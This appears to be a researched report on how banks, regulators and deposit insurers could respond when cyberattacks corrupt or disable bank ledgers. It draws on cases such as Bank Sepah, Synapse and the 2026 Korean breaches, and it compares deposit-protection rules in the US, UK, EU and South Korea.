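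The clean copy is out of date, so the bank has to add every transaction made since. For example, if the last clean copy is from Monday night and shows $3,000 in a customer's account, and the bank shut down on Wednesday evening, the bank has to update that balance with the transactions made in between. It may have a separate log of them. If the intruder damaged the log too, the bank must collect the transactions from whoever else recorded them.

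| Transaction since Monday night | Amount | Who else has a record |
|---|---|---|
| Wages from an employer at another bank | +$1,200 | The employer's bank and the clearing system |
| Card payment at a supermarket | −$80 | The card network and the supermarket's bank |
| Cash from the bank's own machine | −$200 | The machine's internal log |
| Transfer to a friend at the same bank | −$150 | Perhaps only the two customers |

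The correct balance is $3,770. If the bank misses the transfer to the friend, it will show a balance of $3,920, and the friend's account will be $150 short.

The bank then reconciles its rebuilt records by comparing them with those of other institutions. Its payments to and from other banks should add up to the change in its account at the central bank, so a missing wage payment would show up as a gap. The missing transfer between friends would not, because the errors in their two accounts cancel out and leave the bank's total correct. The bank might discover it only when one of them complained.

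Reconciling records by hand is slow. If a bank has 2 million accounts and 0.5% of them don't match, staff have 10,000 discrepancies to resolve. At half an hour each, that would take 100 people more than six working days. Breeden and Mackinnon therefore urge banks to build and test reconciliation software before they need it. They expect the companies that run payment systems to be the main source of clean data, and want them to prepare for that.

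A cautious bank reopens in stages. It might first allow card payments and small cash withdrawals, then ordinary bill and wage payments. It would leave large outgoing transfers until last, because mistakes in them cost the most and are the hardest to undo.

### Bank Sepah, June 2025

On 17 June 2025, during the 12-day war between Israel and Iran, a cyberattack disrupted Bank Sepah, a state-owned Iranian bank that processes military pay. Predatory Sparrow, a hacking group with suspected links to Israel, claimed responsibility. The group said it had "destroyed the data" of the bank, CyberScoop reported.

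Iranian sources at first confirmed the disruption but not the destruction. The Fars news agency reported an attack on the bank's infrastructure and said online services should return within a few hours, according to This Is Beirut's *Cyberattack Hits State-Owned Bank in Iran*. Local media reported trouble with account access, withdrawals and card payments, and The Record's *Pro-Israel hackers claim breach of Iranian bank amid military escalation* adds that petrol stations relying on the bank may have had problems. Two days later, the Azerbaijani news agency Report (2025) cited Iranian media and military sources as saying that attacks had disrupted Sepah and a second bank, Pasargad, and that technicians had restored one of them.

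The best evidence that data was destroyed came a month later from Hamidreza Amouzegar, a senior engineer at Dotin, which supplies software to Iranian banks. Iran International's *Wartime cyberattack wiped data from two major Iranian banks, expert says* (2025) reports his account that Sepah's main data centre had gone offline and all its stored data appeared corrupted. When engineers switched to the disaster recovery site, they found the same damage.

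They turned to a portable data centre in a suitcase, which Dotin had developed after earlier disruptions in 2022. It could run basic banking, mainly card transactions, without the main network. Pasargad had already installed one and restored limited services by the early hours of 19 June. Sepah had not, so engineers rebuilt its system from partial offline backups, and basic card service returned only by 20 June. Amouzegar dated Sepah's full recovery to 27 June, ten days after the attack.

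His account supports the attackers' main claim, but it comes from one engineer at the company that made the suitcase and isn't an official finding. The end date is also doubtful, because Iran International wrote on 19 July that the two banks' cash machines and online banking had stayed largely out of action "until recently". It isn't clear how many records were lost for good. Amouzegar said that losing one day meant more than 30 million transactions "vanished", which could mean that customers couldn't make those payments or that the records of them disappeared.

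Whichever of these dates is used, customers of both banks went without basic services for longer than most customers in the accidental outages of 2024 and 2025. Preparation seems to have saved Pasargad about a day. A more ordinary attack in June 2026 hit four other Iranian banks, and two of them restored card services by the next day, according to Xinhua's *"Limited" cyberattack disrupts 4 Iranian banks' services, no data leakage reported* (2026).

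### Sheltered Harbor

American banks have a shared arrangement for a bank that loses both its main systems and its backups, as Sepah did. It grew out of an attack on the film studio Sony Pictures in November 2014. The attackers erased the company's computers, and it needed 27 days to restore basic operations. US authorities and the financial industry then ran a joint exercise that simulated the same kind of attack on the financial sector. In response, banks, trade associations, core processors and clearing houses set up a non-profit called Sheltered Harbor. Its *Norges Overview Deck* (2025) describes its history and rules.

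The founders first planned a single secure bunker for everyone's data. American Banker's *Banks' underground data vault is evolving* explains that they dropped the idea partly because the bunker might attract attackers. Each member now has its own vault and copies its most important account data into it every night. The vault must be separate from the member's other systems, and its contents must be impossible to alter. An independent auditor checks both requirements before the member receives a certificate.

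Each member also chooses a restoration platform, which can be another bank or a service provider. If its ordinary recovery plan is falling behind, the member can activate the platform, which loads the data from the vault and gives customers access to their money. Meanwhile, the bank's own staff keep repairing its systems.

The vault is a stopgap. It holds the previous night's balances, so the bank still has to reconstruct payments made since then, as described above. It does not restore lending, fraud checks or the rest of the bank's business. It also does not fully protect against slow tampering. Members have to check data for errors and malware before storing it, but a plausible false balance would probably pass and be stored. Older copies would help if the member had kept enough of them.

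Sheltered Harbor has more than 150 participants, which together hold about 72% of US deposit accounts and 70% of retail brokerage assets. Membership is open to institutions of any size, according to the American Bankers Association's *Sheltered Harbor*. But coverage of deposit accounts has hardly grown in the six years since 2019, when it was about 70%. Most of the remaining accounts are probably at small banks and credit unions, which can least afford their own duplicate systems.

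Martin notes in *Thwarting Data Nightmares* that no member had needed to use its vault by late 2022. The arrangement may work well for one bank, but it's harder to say what would happen if several members that had chosen the same restoration platform needed it in the same week.

### Card payments without a ledger

Customers can wait longer for a repair if they can still buy food. Norway has done more than most countries to make that possible. If a shop's terminal loses contact with the banks, customers can still pay with BankAxept, the domestic debit card, for up to six hours. The terminal stores the payment and sends it when the connection returns, and the shop is guaranteed its money. The ESRB's *Advancing macroprudential tools for cyber resilience* (2023) gives the limit as 1,500 kroner (about €150) per purchase, above which the shop has to telephone the bank.

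On 16 May 2022, the busy shopping day before Norway's national holiday, a network fault affected 90,000 payment terminals for several hours. Norway's reserve payment system handled a substantial share of that day's transactions. Since 2021, an extended version of the system has covered outages of up to seven days, but only at larger sellers of necessities such as groceries, medicine and fuel.

The terminal can't check the customer's balance, so someone has to lend money to customers who overspend. The amount of credit is small over a few hours, but the ESRB warns that it could become substantial over seven days. Breeden and Mackinnon recommend similar help in the UK, such as emergency cash or larger overdrafts. They want banks to agree on common terms so that customers aren't confused when one bank offers £200 and another nothing.

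### Could the largest banks pay everyone who left?

While one bank rebuilds its records, depositors at other banks may withdraw their money. In *Cyber Runs*, Duffie and Younger (2019) examined whether the largest US banks had enough liquidity to cover such withdrawals. They studied 12 institutions, each with at least $250 billion in assets, using figures from the third quarter of 2018. The 12 institutions together held $2.8 trillion in wholesale deposits, which are the large balances of companies, funds and other institutions.

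International rules already require big banks to hold enough liquid assets to get through a month of financial stress. Duffie and Younger thought a run set off by a cyberattack could be faster, because a company that can't reach its account can't pay its staff, even if the bank is sound. They added two scenarios harsher than the one in the rules.

| Scenario | Wholesale deposits withdrawn on the first day | Withdrawn within 30 days |
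|---|---|---|
| Existing liquidity rule | 10% | 24% |
| Adverse cyber run | 20% | 50% |
| Severe cyber run | 30% | 75% |

The 12 institutions' liquid assets came to about 78% of their wholesale deposits, just enough in total for the severe run. But only about 25% was in reserves at the Federal Reserve, which a bank can pay out the same day, and depositors in the severe run withdraw 30% on day one. Cash from selling Treasury securities arrives a day later, and mortgage securities take longer to sell in bulk. In Duffie and Younger's model, a typical large bank survived the adverse run comfortably and fell moderately short in the severe one. They thought it could cover the shortfall by borrowing against its securities, from the market or the Federal Reserve.

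Custody banks, which look after investments for other firms, were weaker. Their liquid assets covered only about half their wholesale deposits, so a severe run would leave them short by about a quarter of those deposits.

Duffie and Younger call their withdrawal rates "highly conjectural" and assume that banks could sell securities without pushing down the price. Younger worked for JPMorgan Chase, one of the banks in the sample. The paper is fairly good evidence that the giant banks had plenty of liquidity in 2018, but it contains little evidence about smaller banks and none about whether households would run.

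#### A spare bank for emergencies

Even if every bank has enough cash, payments may slow because firms are afraid to send money through a bank that might be attacked next. In 2017, five institutions originated more than 60% of the payments on the Automated Clearing House, the US network that carries most wages and many bills. Companies might move their cash into money market funds, which hold safe short-term debt, but these funds have no direct link to the payment system, so companies couldn't easily run a payroll from them.

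Duffie and Younger suggested an "emergency payment node", a bank that would stay closed until a crisis. Its only assets would be deposits at the Federal Reserve, so it could not make bad loans. Banks, securities dealers, money market funds and similar firms would each keep a nearly empty account there. If a large bank stopped operating, the node would open and those firms could pay one another through it. It would be harder to attack than an ordinary bank because it would have few customers, connections and functions.

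Duffie and Younger acknowledged that somebody would have to pay to keep the node, a dormant bank, ready, and that each test of it would give an intruder a chance to plant something. They also recognized that a perfectly safe bank would tempt depositors, so opening it could speed up withdrawals from other banks. They proposed to pay no interest, cap opening balances and close the node as soon as the crisis ended. Those limits would probably help, but the cap might have to rise in a long outage, when firms need larger balances to keep paying. Households would have no account at the node and would benefit only indirectly, if it kept money moving between the firms that serve them.

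### Lending to a bank that is offline

Central banks have lent to solvent banks with computer trouble before. In 1985 a software failure left the Bank of New York unable to deliver large quantities of securities, and the Federal Reserve lent it $23 billion.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the shortage of reserves was mostly at banks that were still operating. Money and Banking's *Cyber risk, financial stability and the payments system* explains that US banks then held only $13 billion in reserves overnight but sent more than $1.6 trillion a day over Fedwire, so each dollar changed hands about 125 times a day. When several large banks stopped operating, the money they received got stuck in their accounts. The Federal Reserve made up the shortfall by buying Treasury securities and lending to banks. If a cyberattack takes a bank offline, the banks waiting for its payments may need a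 loan before the offline bank does.

If the offline bank does ask to borrow, the central bank needs to know which loans or securities it is offering as collateral, what they are worth and whether the central bank can take legal ownership of them. It also has to judge whether the bank is solvent. The ESRB points out that all of these steps need data, which a cyberattack may have made inaccessible. An ordinary bank short of cash does not have this problem. Receiving the loan is easier, since the central bank only has to credit the bank's reserve account. But the bank then needs a working connection to send the money on, and a reliable ledger to know whom to pay.

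A bank can prepare for part of this by pledging collateral to the central bank in advance. If it pledged $5 billion of mortgages last year and the central bank keeps its own record of them, it may be able to borrow against them by telephone. But banks are reluctant to use the Federal Reserve's standing loan facility because others may see borrowing from it as a sign of weakness. The ESRB also warns that emergency lending can be slow when borrowers are unprepared or when many ask at once.

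### Withdrawal limits, suspensions and bank holidays

If lending isn't enough, a bank or the authorities can slow or stop withdrawals. Each method changes what depositors have reason to fear.

A withdrawal limit makes cash last longer. Suppose a bank has $200 million in banknotes and a million customers. If 10% of them withdraw $1,000 each per day, the notes run out in two days. With a limit of $200, they last ten days. Customers get money for food and can see that the cash machines still work. But everyone else can also see from the limit that something is wrong. If 60% of customers then withdraw $200 each day, they take out $120 million a day, more than before the limit. A limit therefore works best when the bank can explain it as a temporary effect of the repair and when cards still work.

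A suspension, which lawyers call a moratorium, temporarily stops all of a bank's payments. It ends the run on that bank and lets engineers work without new transactions arriving. But customers lose access to their money, which is what many of them feared. People with accounts at similar banks may then withdraw their money while they can.

A bank holiday closes every bank at once, so nobody can gain by moving money from one to another. In March 1933, President Franklin Roosevelt closed all US banks for a week, then let those that officials judged sound reopen in stages. Within two weeks of the reopening, Americans had redeposited more than half of the cash they had hoarded. Greek banks closed for three weeks in 2015 and reopened with tight limits on cash withdrawals, and the government lifted the last controls in 2019. The European Systemic Risk Board notes that EU rules do not provide for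 a nationwide holiday, though governments could still declare one. It warns that long closures can erode public confidence.

The American holiday worked largely because people believed the reopened banks were safe. After an integrity attack, officials would have to vouch for the banks' records as well as their solvency, and might not be able to do so in a week. Most people also now pay by card, so closing the banks would affect households with no cash the same day.

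Announcing a reopening date is risky too. The fix promised within hours at Bank Sepah came several days late, and customers who have seen one such promise broken have less reason to believe the next. Breeden and Mackinnon advise banks to write messages in advance and adapt them to the incident. Banks are less likely to be proved wrong if they announce when they will give the next update and what customers can do until then, rather than when service will be restored.

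### Planning for the "day after"

By October 2026 the largest US banks were planning what to do after an AI-related catastrophe as well as how to prevent one. Mills (2026) reports in *Wall Street prepares for AI's "day after"* that their plans covered protecting accounts, reassuring customers and keeping operations running through a large-scale attack. The same banks had been among the early testers of Anthropic's Mythos, so they had seen what such a model could find in their systems.

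Financial firms have to prepare for disasters of this kind, so the planning does not mean that the banks expected an attack soon. They told Mills that they had seen no evidence of a hack affecting customers' funds. Mills's report doesn't describe the plans in any detail, so outsiders cannot tell whether the banks have practised restoring a corrupted ledger or have only decided who would speak to the press. Banks have reason to keep such plans private, since an attacker could use them.

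British authorities publish somewhat more. In April 2026 the Bank of England began a test of how financial firms would cope with losing a cloud provider. The Bank's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* gives summer 2027 as the date for the test's findings. Participation is voluntary, and the test is meant to explore weaknesses rather than pass or fail firms.

According to Mills, it was unclear how much planning the US government itself had done. Individual banks can restore their ledgers and write to their customers, but they can't keep Fedwire open late, lend to the whole system or declare a bank holiday. Federal officials would have to make those decisions, possibly within hours and before anyone knew which banks' records were sound.

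## What deposit insurance covers after a cyberattack

When a bank is in trouble, officials usually begin by telling people that their insured deposits are safe, as they have been in the United States since 1933. Deposit insurance repays people when their bank fails, but not when a thief empties an account or when a sound bank is offline and its customers can't reach their money.

### What triggers a payment

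The FDIC pays out after a state or federal authority closes a bank. Tioga-Franklin Savings Bank, for example, failed in August 2026 and was expected to cost the insurance fund $5.5 million. Sanneh (2026), in *Fifth bank fails in 2026 as drip of small-bank closures continues*, notes that the closure made 2026 the worst year for bank failures since 2023.

EU law has a narrower test. An authority must find that the bank can't repay deposits "for reasons which are directly related to its financial circumstances" and has no current prospect of doing so. A solvent bank that can't repay because a cyberattack disabled its computers doesn't meet this test. The UK kept the same test after leaving the EU.

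South Korea's legal trigger for deposit insurance is broader, since a suspension of deposit payments can itself count as an insured event. In practice, the authorities have used this provision for banks in financial trouble.

American law also lets an authority close a bank that is likely to be unable to meet its depositors' demands in the normal course of business, and a bank that could never rebuild its ledger would presumably qualify. But closing a bank is hard to reverse, so officials would be reluctant to do it while engineers still hoped to restore the systems within days.

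| | Limit per person, per bank | When insured money should arrive |
|---|---|---|
| US | $250,000 | As soon as possible; usually within a few days |
| UK | £120,000 | Within 7 working days |
| EU | €100,000 | Within 7 working days |
| South Korea | 100 million won (about $74,000) | Up to 2 months to decide on payment after a suspension, with a possible third; advance payments can come sooner |

South Korea doubled its deposit insurance limit in September 2025, and the UK raised its limit from £85,000 that December. The US limit applies separately to each type of account ownership, so a couple can have $500,000 insured in a joint account and another $250,000 each in their own names.

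The European deadlines start when an authority declares that deposits are unavailable, not when customers lose access. In the EU, the authority has up to five working days to decide after it is first satisfied that the bank has failed to repay money due. A depositor could therefore wait 12 working days, more than two weeks, without anyone missing a deadline.

### Three households

The table shows what happens to three households: an intruder takes 8,000 from the first household's account, the second household's bank is offline for ten days, and the third has 300,000 in a bank that fails. It also shows what happens if the first household is instead tricked into sending the 8,000 to a criminal. The amounts are in dollars, pounds or euros, depending on the country.

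| | US | UK | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder takes 8,000 | The bank refunds all but $50 if the customer reports quickly; temporary credit within 10 business days if the inquiry takes longer | The bank refunds all but £35 at most, by the end of the next business day | The bank refunds all but €50 at most, by the end of the next business day |
| Customer is tricked into sending 8,000 | Usually nobody pays | The sending and receiving banks share the refund, normally within 5 business days | Usually nobody pays |
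| Bank is offline for 10 days | The bank may owe proven losses; no quick deadline | The bank may owe charges and interest, and sometimes a payment for distress | The bank may owe charges and interest |
| Bank fails with 300,000 in the account | The FDIC pays $250,000 | The compensation scheme pays £120,000 | The national scheme pays €100,000 |

#### The emptied account

The first household gets its refund from its own bank under payments law, which in the United States is the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978. A customer whose card or password has been stolen can lose up to $50 if she tells the bank within two business days of finding out, and up to $500 if she takes longer. If she doesn't report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that first shows one, she may have to bear the full loss from any thefts after those 60 days.

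A US bank has ten business days to investigate. In many cases it can take up to 45 days if it credits the disputed money to the customer's account within the first ten business days. Even ten business days is a long wait for someone with no other savings. British and EU banks must refund the money by the end of the next business day, under the Payment Services Regulations 2017 and the EU's second Payment Services Directive, unless they suspect the customer of fraud. Under these rules, a customer who was grossly negligent can lose the whole amount.

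In the United States, small businesses have less protection than consumers. A business may bear the loss if it and the bank agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank followed it in good faith. British law gives very small firms much the same rights as consumers.

These laws work well for one stolen password, but they also make the bank bear the losses from a mass theft. Suppose intruders take $5,000 from each of 10,000 customers of a bank with $100 million in capital. The bank owes them $50 million, half its capital. If the bank fails before refunding them, they have a good argument that it still owed them the money, but the FDIC will start from a ledger that shows their accounts as empty.

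#### The payment made by mistake

A caller who knows a customer's income and loan limit, the kind of data stolen from Korean firms in October, can sound very much like the customer's bank.

In the United States, whether a bank must refund a scam victim depends largely on who made the transfer. If a scammer persuades a customer to read out a security code and then makes the transfer himself, the law generally treats it as unauthorised, and the bank must refund it. The law generally doesn't treat the transfer as unauthorised if he persuades the customer to make it. Zelle's own rules have required refunds since 2023, but only for some impostor scams.

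Since October 2024, UK banks have had to refund customers who are tricked into sending a domestic bank transfer. A customer can get back up to £85,000, less an excess of up to £100, and the sending and receiving banks split the cost equally. In the EU, a bank usually owes nothing for a payment the customer approved, although it can be liable if it failed to check that the payee's name matched the account. EU negotiators agreed in November 2025 that banks should refund customers deceived by someone posing as the bank, but those rules don't apply yet.

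#### Ten days without a bank

The second household still owns all its money, so it has nothing to claim from a deposit insurer. Its losses are a late fee on the rent and interest on a credit card, and it may have to borrow from relatives for a few days.

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act makes an American bank liable for damages when it fails to carry out a proper payment instruction. But the bank has a defence if the customer knew about the technical fault when she tried to pay, as every customer would after the first morning of a ten-day outage. The bank also has a defence if the cause was outside its control and it took reasonable care, though both points would be open to dispute after a cyberattack.

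A little-known part of the same law may help her more. If a malfunction stops an electronic payment to someone who has agreed to be paid that way, her obligation to pay is suspended until the fault is repaired, unless the payee demands another form of payment in writing. A tenant may therefore be legally allowed to delay rent due on Friday, but this rule doesn't help her buy food from a shop that wants payment now.

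British and EU law can require a bank to cover the charges and interest caused by a late or missing payment, except after abnormal events it could not have avoided. In the UK, a customer unhappy with the bank's answer can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can also award money for distress. TSB paid £32.7 million in redress after its failed IT migration in 2018. Compensation like this comes weeks or months after the outage, too late to help a household get through the week.

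#### A bank that fails

Deposit insurance was designed for the third household. In the United States, that household's first $250,000 should be available quickly. *Deposit Inflows and Outflows in Failing Banks* (Martin, Puri and Ufier, 2018) reports that when a US bank closes on a Friday, insured depositors have always been able to reach their money by the following Monday.

The remaining $50,000 becomes a claim on whatever the FDIC can recover by selling the bank's assets. If the household recovered 75%, the historical average for creditors of failed US banks, it would eventually get $37,500 and lose $12,500. The FDIC may pay some of this money early. When Silicon Valley Bank failed, the FDIC at first promised uninsured depositors an advance payment and a certificate for the rest.

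A British household would have £180,000 above the limit, and an EU household would have €200,000. Both the UK and the EU offer temporary extra cover to some people, including those who have recently sold a home. In the UK, this goes up to £1.4 million for six months.

### How much money the insurer has

The US deposit insurance fund held $161.1 billion at the end of June 2026, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Quarterly Banking Profile* (2026). That was 1.48% of insured deposits, which implies that insured deposits totaled about $10.9 trillion. The legal minimum is 1.35%, and the fund was barely above it a year earlier, at 1.36%. The FDIC's longer-term target is 2%, according to regreport.info's *2% designated reserve ratio continued for FDIC insurance fund* (2025).

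The deposit insurance fund holds a cent and a half for each insured dollar, but it has to cover only the losses when a bank fails, because the bank still has loans and securities to sell. Martin and colleagues calculate that failures of banks with $1 billion to $10 billion in assets cost the FDIC an average of 18% of those assets between 2007 and 2014. At that rate, the fund's $161.1 billion would cover the failure of banks with about $900 billion in assets, or roughly 3.5% of the commercial banking system. The rate might be lower for large banks.

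Almost 500 banks failed from 2008 to 2013, at a cost of about $73 billion to the FDIC's deposit insurance fund. The fund's balance fell to minus $20.9 billion at the end of 2009, after the FDIC set aside money for expected failures, but the fund still had cash and insured depositors still got their money. The FDIC can also borrow from the Treasury and charge banks more.

*FDIC proposes slim resolution plans, lower insurance fees* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the FDIC proposed charging banks less for deposit insurance, citing the health of its insurance fund. The FDIC also proposed requiring less planning from big banks for their own failure. The fund does look healthy enough for ordinary failures, but its ratio to insured deposits rose recently in part because insured deposits fell. ABA Banking Journal reports that in the second quarter of 2026, domestic deposits grew by $142.7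 billion while uninsured deposits grew by $317.4 billion. That shift also leaves banks with more deposits whose owners have a reason to run.

### Whose records does the insurer use?

To repay depositors over a weekend, the insurer needs the failed bank's records of how much each of them had. It adds up each person's accounts and pays the total up to the insurance limit. US banks with two million or more deposit accounts generally must have systems that can calculate these amounts within 24 hours of the bank's failure. British banks must be able to produce a file with similar information, called a single customer view, within 24 hours of a request.

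The collapse of Synapse, an American technology company, shows what can happen when the records don't agree. Synapse connected savings apps such as Yotta to the banks that held their customers' money. Customers saw their own balances in the app, but the banks often pooled the money of thousands of customers in one account and relied on Synapse's ledger to determine how much belonged to each.

Synapse filed for bankruptcy in April 2024. The next month Evolve Bank & Trust, one of its partner banks, lost access to Synapse's system and froze payments. More than 100,000 people were locked out of about $265 million. Jelena McWilliams, the court-appointed trustee and a former chair of the FDIC, found that the banks held between $65 million and $96 million less than customers were owed. The banks disagreed with Synapse, and with one another, about where the missing money had gone.

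Many of these customers had believed the FDIC insured their savings, but it paid nothing because no bank had failed. Even if Evolve had failed, the FDIC would have needed reliable records of who owned the money in the pooled accounts before it could apply the insurance limit to each person. In September 2024, the FDIC proposed that banks keep such records themselves and reconcile them every day.

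An integrity attack could leave a bank's own customers in a similar position. Suppose ten customers have $100,000 each, all of it insured. An intruder changes the ledger so that one of them appears to have $910,000 and the other nine $10,000 each. The total is still $1 million, so checking the total would not reveal the change.

| | True balance | Balance on the altered ledger | Insurance paid from the altered ledger |
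|---|---|---|---|
| One customer | $100,000 | $910,000 | $250,000 |
| Each of nine others | $100,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| All ten | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $340,000 |

If the bank failed and the FDIC paid from this ledger, nine people would be $90,000 short and one would have $150,000 too much. A system that can calculate everyone's insurance in 24 hours would still produce these errors. The FDIC would first have to find a clean copy of the ledger, which is the same slow work a bank does when it rebuilds its own.

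Some of the money at Synapse seems to have been missing, whereas an integrity attack may leave all of a bank's loans and securities in place. Customers would then have a better chance of getting everything back once somebody works out who owns what. But the FDIC's record of paying by Monday comes from failures in which it could read the ledger, usually had time to prepare, and often found another bank to take over the accounts. Few banks would agree over a weekend to take on deposits whose size nobody could confirm.

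### The exception of March 2023

The US government can sometimes protect deposits above the insurance limit. GAO's *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2025), a review by Congress's auditors, describes how the government did so after Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed.

A 1991 law requires the FDIC to deal with a failed bank in the way that costs the insurance fund least, and bars it from protecting uninsured depositors if that would add to the fund's losses. The law has an exception for systemic risk, which two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board must recommend in writing. The Treasury secretary must then consult the president and determine that following the usual rule would seriously harm the economy or financial stability, and that the exception would avoid or reduce the harm.

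On Friday, 10 March 2023, the FDIC announced that Silicon Valley Bank's uninsured depositors would not have full protection. In its later account, the FDIC links that announcement to the failure of Signature, which lost 20% of its deposits within hours. By Sunday evening, about two days after the announcement, the government had guaranteed every deposit at both banks.

GAO concludes that the decision probably helped prevent further instability. Withdrawals from smaller banks slowed the following week, but nobody can know whether they would have slowed without it. The Federal Reserve's emergency lending programme, announced on the same day as the decision, may also have contributed.

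In November 2023, the FDIC estimated the cost of protecting the uninsured depositors at $16.3 billion. The law requires banks to repay such losses, so the FDIC charged them a special fee based on their uninsured deposits. It exempted the first $5 billion at each bank, so large banks paid nearly all of the fee. This kept the cost off the federal budget, but sound banks paid for the mistakes of two badly managed ones.

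#### What the exception could do in a cyber run

In 2008, the FDIC used the exception to insure checking accounts without limit at banks that were still open. Congress has since narrowed it to banks that have already failed, and the FDIC now needs Congress's approval for any widely available guarantee of bank debts.

Suppose an attack takes three banks offline and worried companies start withdrawing money from 30 others. None of the 33 has failed, so the Treasury couldn't use the exception for any of them. The Federal Reserve could lend to the 30 still operating. A guarantee for their depositors would need a vote in Congress, which might take longer than the run.

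If one of the banks failed, the two boards would have to judge within a day or two whether others were likely to follow. In 2023 their staff looked at deposit outflows, liquidity and borrowing capacity. After a cyberattack, the banks that most concerned them might be unable to supply those figures.

### How a failing bank attracted new deposits

Guaranteeing deposits creates moral hazard, the tendency of people to take more risk when someone else will bear the loss. A depositor who can't lose money has little reason to care how her bank is run, so a reckless bank can keep attracting deposits. Martin and colleagues studied an unusually clear case of this.

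The bank, which the researchers don't name, had about $2 billion in assets, mostly home loans. After it failed, the FDIC gathered its records, and they used them to rebuild the daily balance of every account from early 2006 onwards. The researchers counted a depositor as having left if an account's balance fell by at least 75% and stayed low for at least 61 days.

Insurance made depositors at a bank that later failed much more likely to keep their money there. In a calm period in 2006, depositors emptied uninsured checking and savings accounts only about 2.5 percentage points more often than insured ones. After regulators publicly ordered the bank to fix its finances, about a year before it failed, the gap grew to 18 points. The temporary guarantee of 2008 kept deposits in the bank about as well as ordinary insurance did, even though it was new and few depositors could have known its details.

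Many of the uninsured depositors who left withdrew much more than the amount above the insurance limit, and some emptied their accounts. A run by uninsured depositors can therefore drain a good deal of insured money as well.

Meanwhile, the bank replaced about a third of its deposits with new money in its last year, when information about its troubles was publicly available. About half of the new money came in the final 90 days. Most of the new depositors were small banks and credit unions around the country that found the bank through websites listing interest rates. They put their money into fixed-term deposits that paid more than the market rate, in amounts just under the insurance limit.

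This made sense for the depositors, who earned extra interest while the FDIC carried the risk. Their money also kept a failing bank open and replaced most of the uninsured deposits that had left, so those withdrawals put less pressure on the bank's managers than they should have. The study also finds that more than 2,000 other banks that faced similar action from regulators came to rely more on large deposits just under the limit, so the pattern is probably not unique to one bank.

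The bank had to pay extra even for deposits that carried no risk of loss. Martin and colleagues suggest that the extra interest may have compensated depositors for the possible inconvenience of a failure, and that ordinary households stayed away because they didn't know how smoothly the FDIC usually handles one. A cyberattack would make that inconvenience much larger. It would also prevent the bank from replacing the deposits it is losing, since a bank that is offline can't advertise a higher rate or take in new deposits.

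### Proposals to insure more

Most of the recent proposals to change deposit insurance in the United States are about businesses. A company with 100 employees who earn $5,000 a month needs $500,000 in its account on payday, and half of that is uninsured. It could spread the money over several banks, but running a payroll from all of them would be a nuisance. In 2023 the FDIC preferred a much higher limit for business payment accounts alone to either a higher limit for everyone or unlimited insurance.

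Senators Bill Hagerty and Angela Alsobrooks have tried to turn this idea into law, introducing the *Main Street Depositor Protection Act* in October 2025 and a revised bill in March 2026. American Banker's *House gives deposit insurance reform another try* reports that the first version would have covered accounts up to $20 million and that the sponsors then cut the limit to $10 million. The article calls the latest version a significant retreat.

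Under the March bill, the FDIC would choose between $250,000 and $5 million in extra coverage for accounts that pay no interest at eligible banks and credit unions (Senator Bill Hagerty's office, *Updated bipartisan bill would expand deposit insurance coverage for noninterest-bearing transaction accounts*, 2026). Even the smallest amount would fully insure the company with the $500,000 payroll. Representative Frank Lucas introduced a matching bill in the House.

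There is some evidence that higher limits calm depositors. When the US limit rose from $100,000 to $250,000 in October 2008, Martin and colleagues compared withdrawals in the 36 days before and after at the failing bank they studied. The chance of a withdrawal fell from 5.1% to 4.7% for newly insured deposits, and from 8.1% to 5.1% for fixed-term deposits. These are modest effects at one bank during an eventful month, so they don't show how much a higher limit would reduce withdrawals in a fast run.

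GAO reports the usual objection that depositors and banks will manage risk less carefully if they expect the government to cover their losses. The sponsors have partly answered it by choosing accounts that pay no interest, because people use these to pay bills rather than to seek high rates at weak banks. The deposits that flowed into the bank in the study would not have qualified.

The objection is also weaker for cyber risk than for bad loans. A company's treasurer can read a bank's accounts and worry about its losses on bonds, but she can't inspect its backups or find out how quickly it installs patches. If depositors never rewarded good security, insuring them does little to weaken banks' incentive to maintain it, and supervisors have to provide the pressure either way.

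Cost is a more practical problem. If the extra coverage added $1 trillion to insured deposits and the fund stayed the same size, it would fall from 1.48% of insured deposits to about 1.36%, just above the legal minimum. The FDIC could raise its fees to rebuild the ratio, but it has just proposed lowering them.

#### Would any of this help someone who is locked out?

Raising the deposit insurance limit to $5 million, or removing it, would not directly help a family with $3,000 in an offline bank. The family's deposit is already fully insured, but it still couldn't use the money to buy groceries. The bills to raise the limit might help the family indirectly. If companies with accounts at the same bank felt safer, fewer of them would withdraw when the systems came back, and the bank would be less likely to run short of cash.

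The family needs a small part of its own money quickly. Deposit insurers have made similar payments before. When South Korea suspended seven savings banks in September 2011, depositors could draw advances of up to 20 million won within days, long before anyone had settled the banks' affairs. Until the end of 2023, EU countries whose deposit insurance schemes paid slowly had to give depositors enough to live on within five working days of a request.

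A similar advance for customers of an offline bank would cost little. If a million households drew $500 each, the FDIC would lend $500 million, about 0.3% of its insurance fund, and the bank could repay the money after reopening. Congress would have to allow the FDIC to pay customers of a bank that has not failed. The FDIC would also need a customer list stored outside the bank's damaged systems, and would have to accept some false claims. If 2% of the payments went to people with no account at the bank, the loss would be $10 million.

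## What depositors have done after cyberattacks and in past runs

South Korea has provided the largest recent test of whether customers withdraw money after attacks on solvent banks. Demand deposits, which customers can withdraw at any time, fell at the country's five largest banks from 675.5 trillion won on 30 September 2026 to 655.4 trillion on 11 October (Park 2026, *Banks race to ramp up AI defenses as deposits fall after cyberattacks*). The drop of 20.1 trillion won ($15 billion), or about 3%, came in the 11 days that began with Shinhan's disclosure of a breach. Fixed-term deposits, which customers agree to leave for a set period, fell by a little over 2.7 trillion won, or about 0.3%.

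### Did the attacks cause the fall in Korea?

The timing suggests that the hacks led depositors to withdraw money. Fixed-term deposits had grown for five months in a row, largely because customers were moving money out of demand deposits, and then both fell together. On 14 October, *해킹 사태에 자금 썰물…단기 금리 올려 '집토끼' 잡는 은행들* (2026), in the Korean outlet 이데일리, described money flowing out after the hacks. Banks were raising the interest on three-month deposits above 3% and offering up to 4% on special accounts to keep customers.

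Customers also had some reason to worry. The number of victims kept growing after mid-October, and by 5 November hackers had breached 37 firms and leaked more than 470,000 records, according to 구 (2026), in *全 금융권 덮친 ‘해킹 쇼크’… 한 달 새 37곳 털려*. Thieves stole about 1 billion won (roughly $750,000), a tiny amount compared with the deposits that moved.

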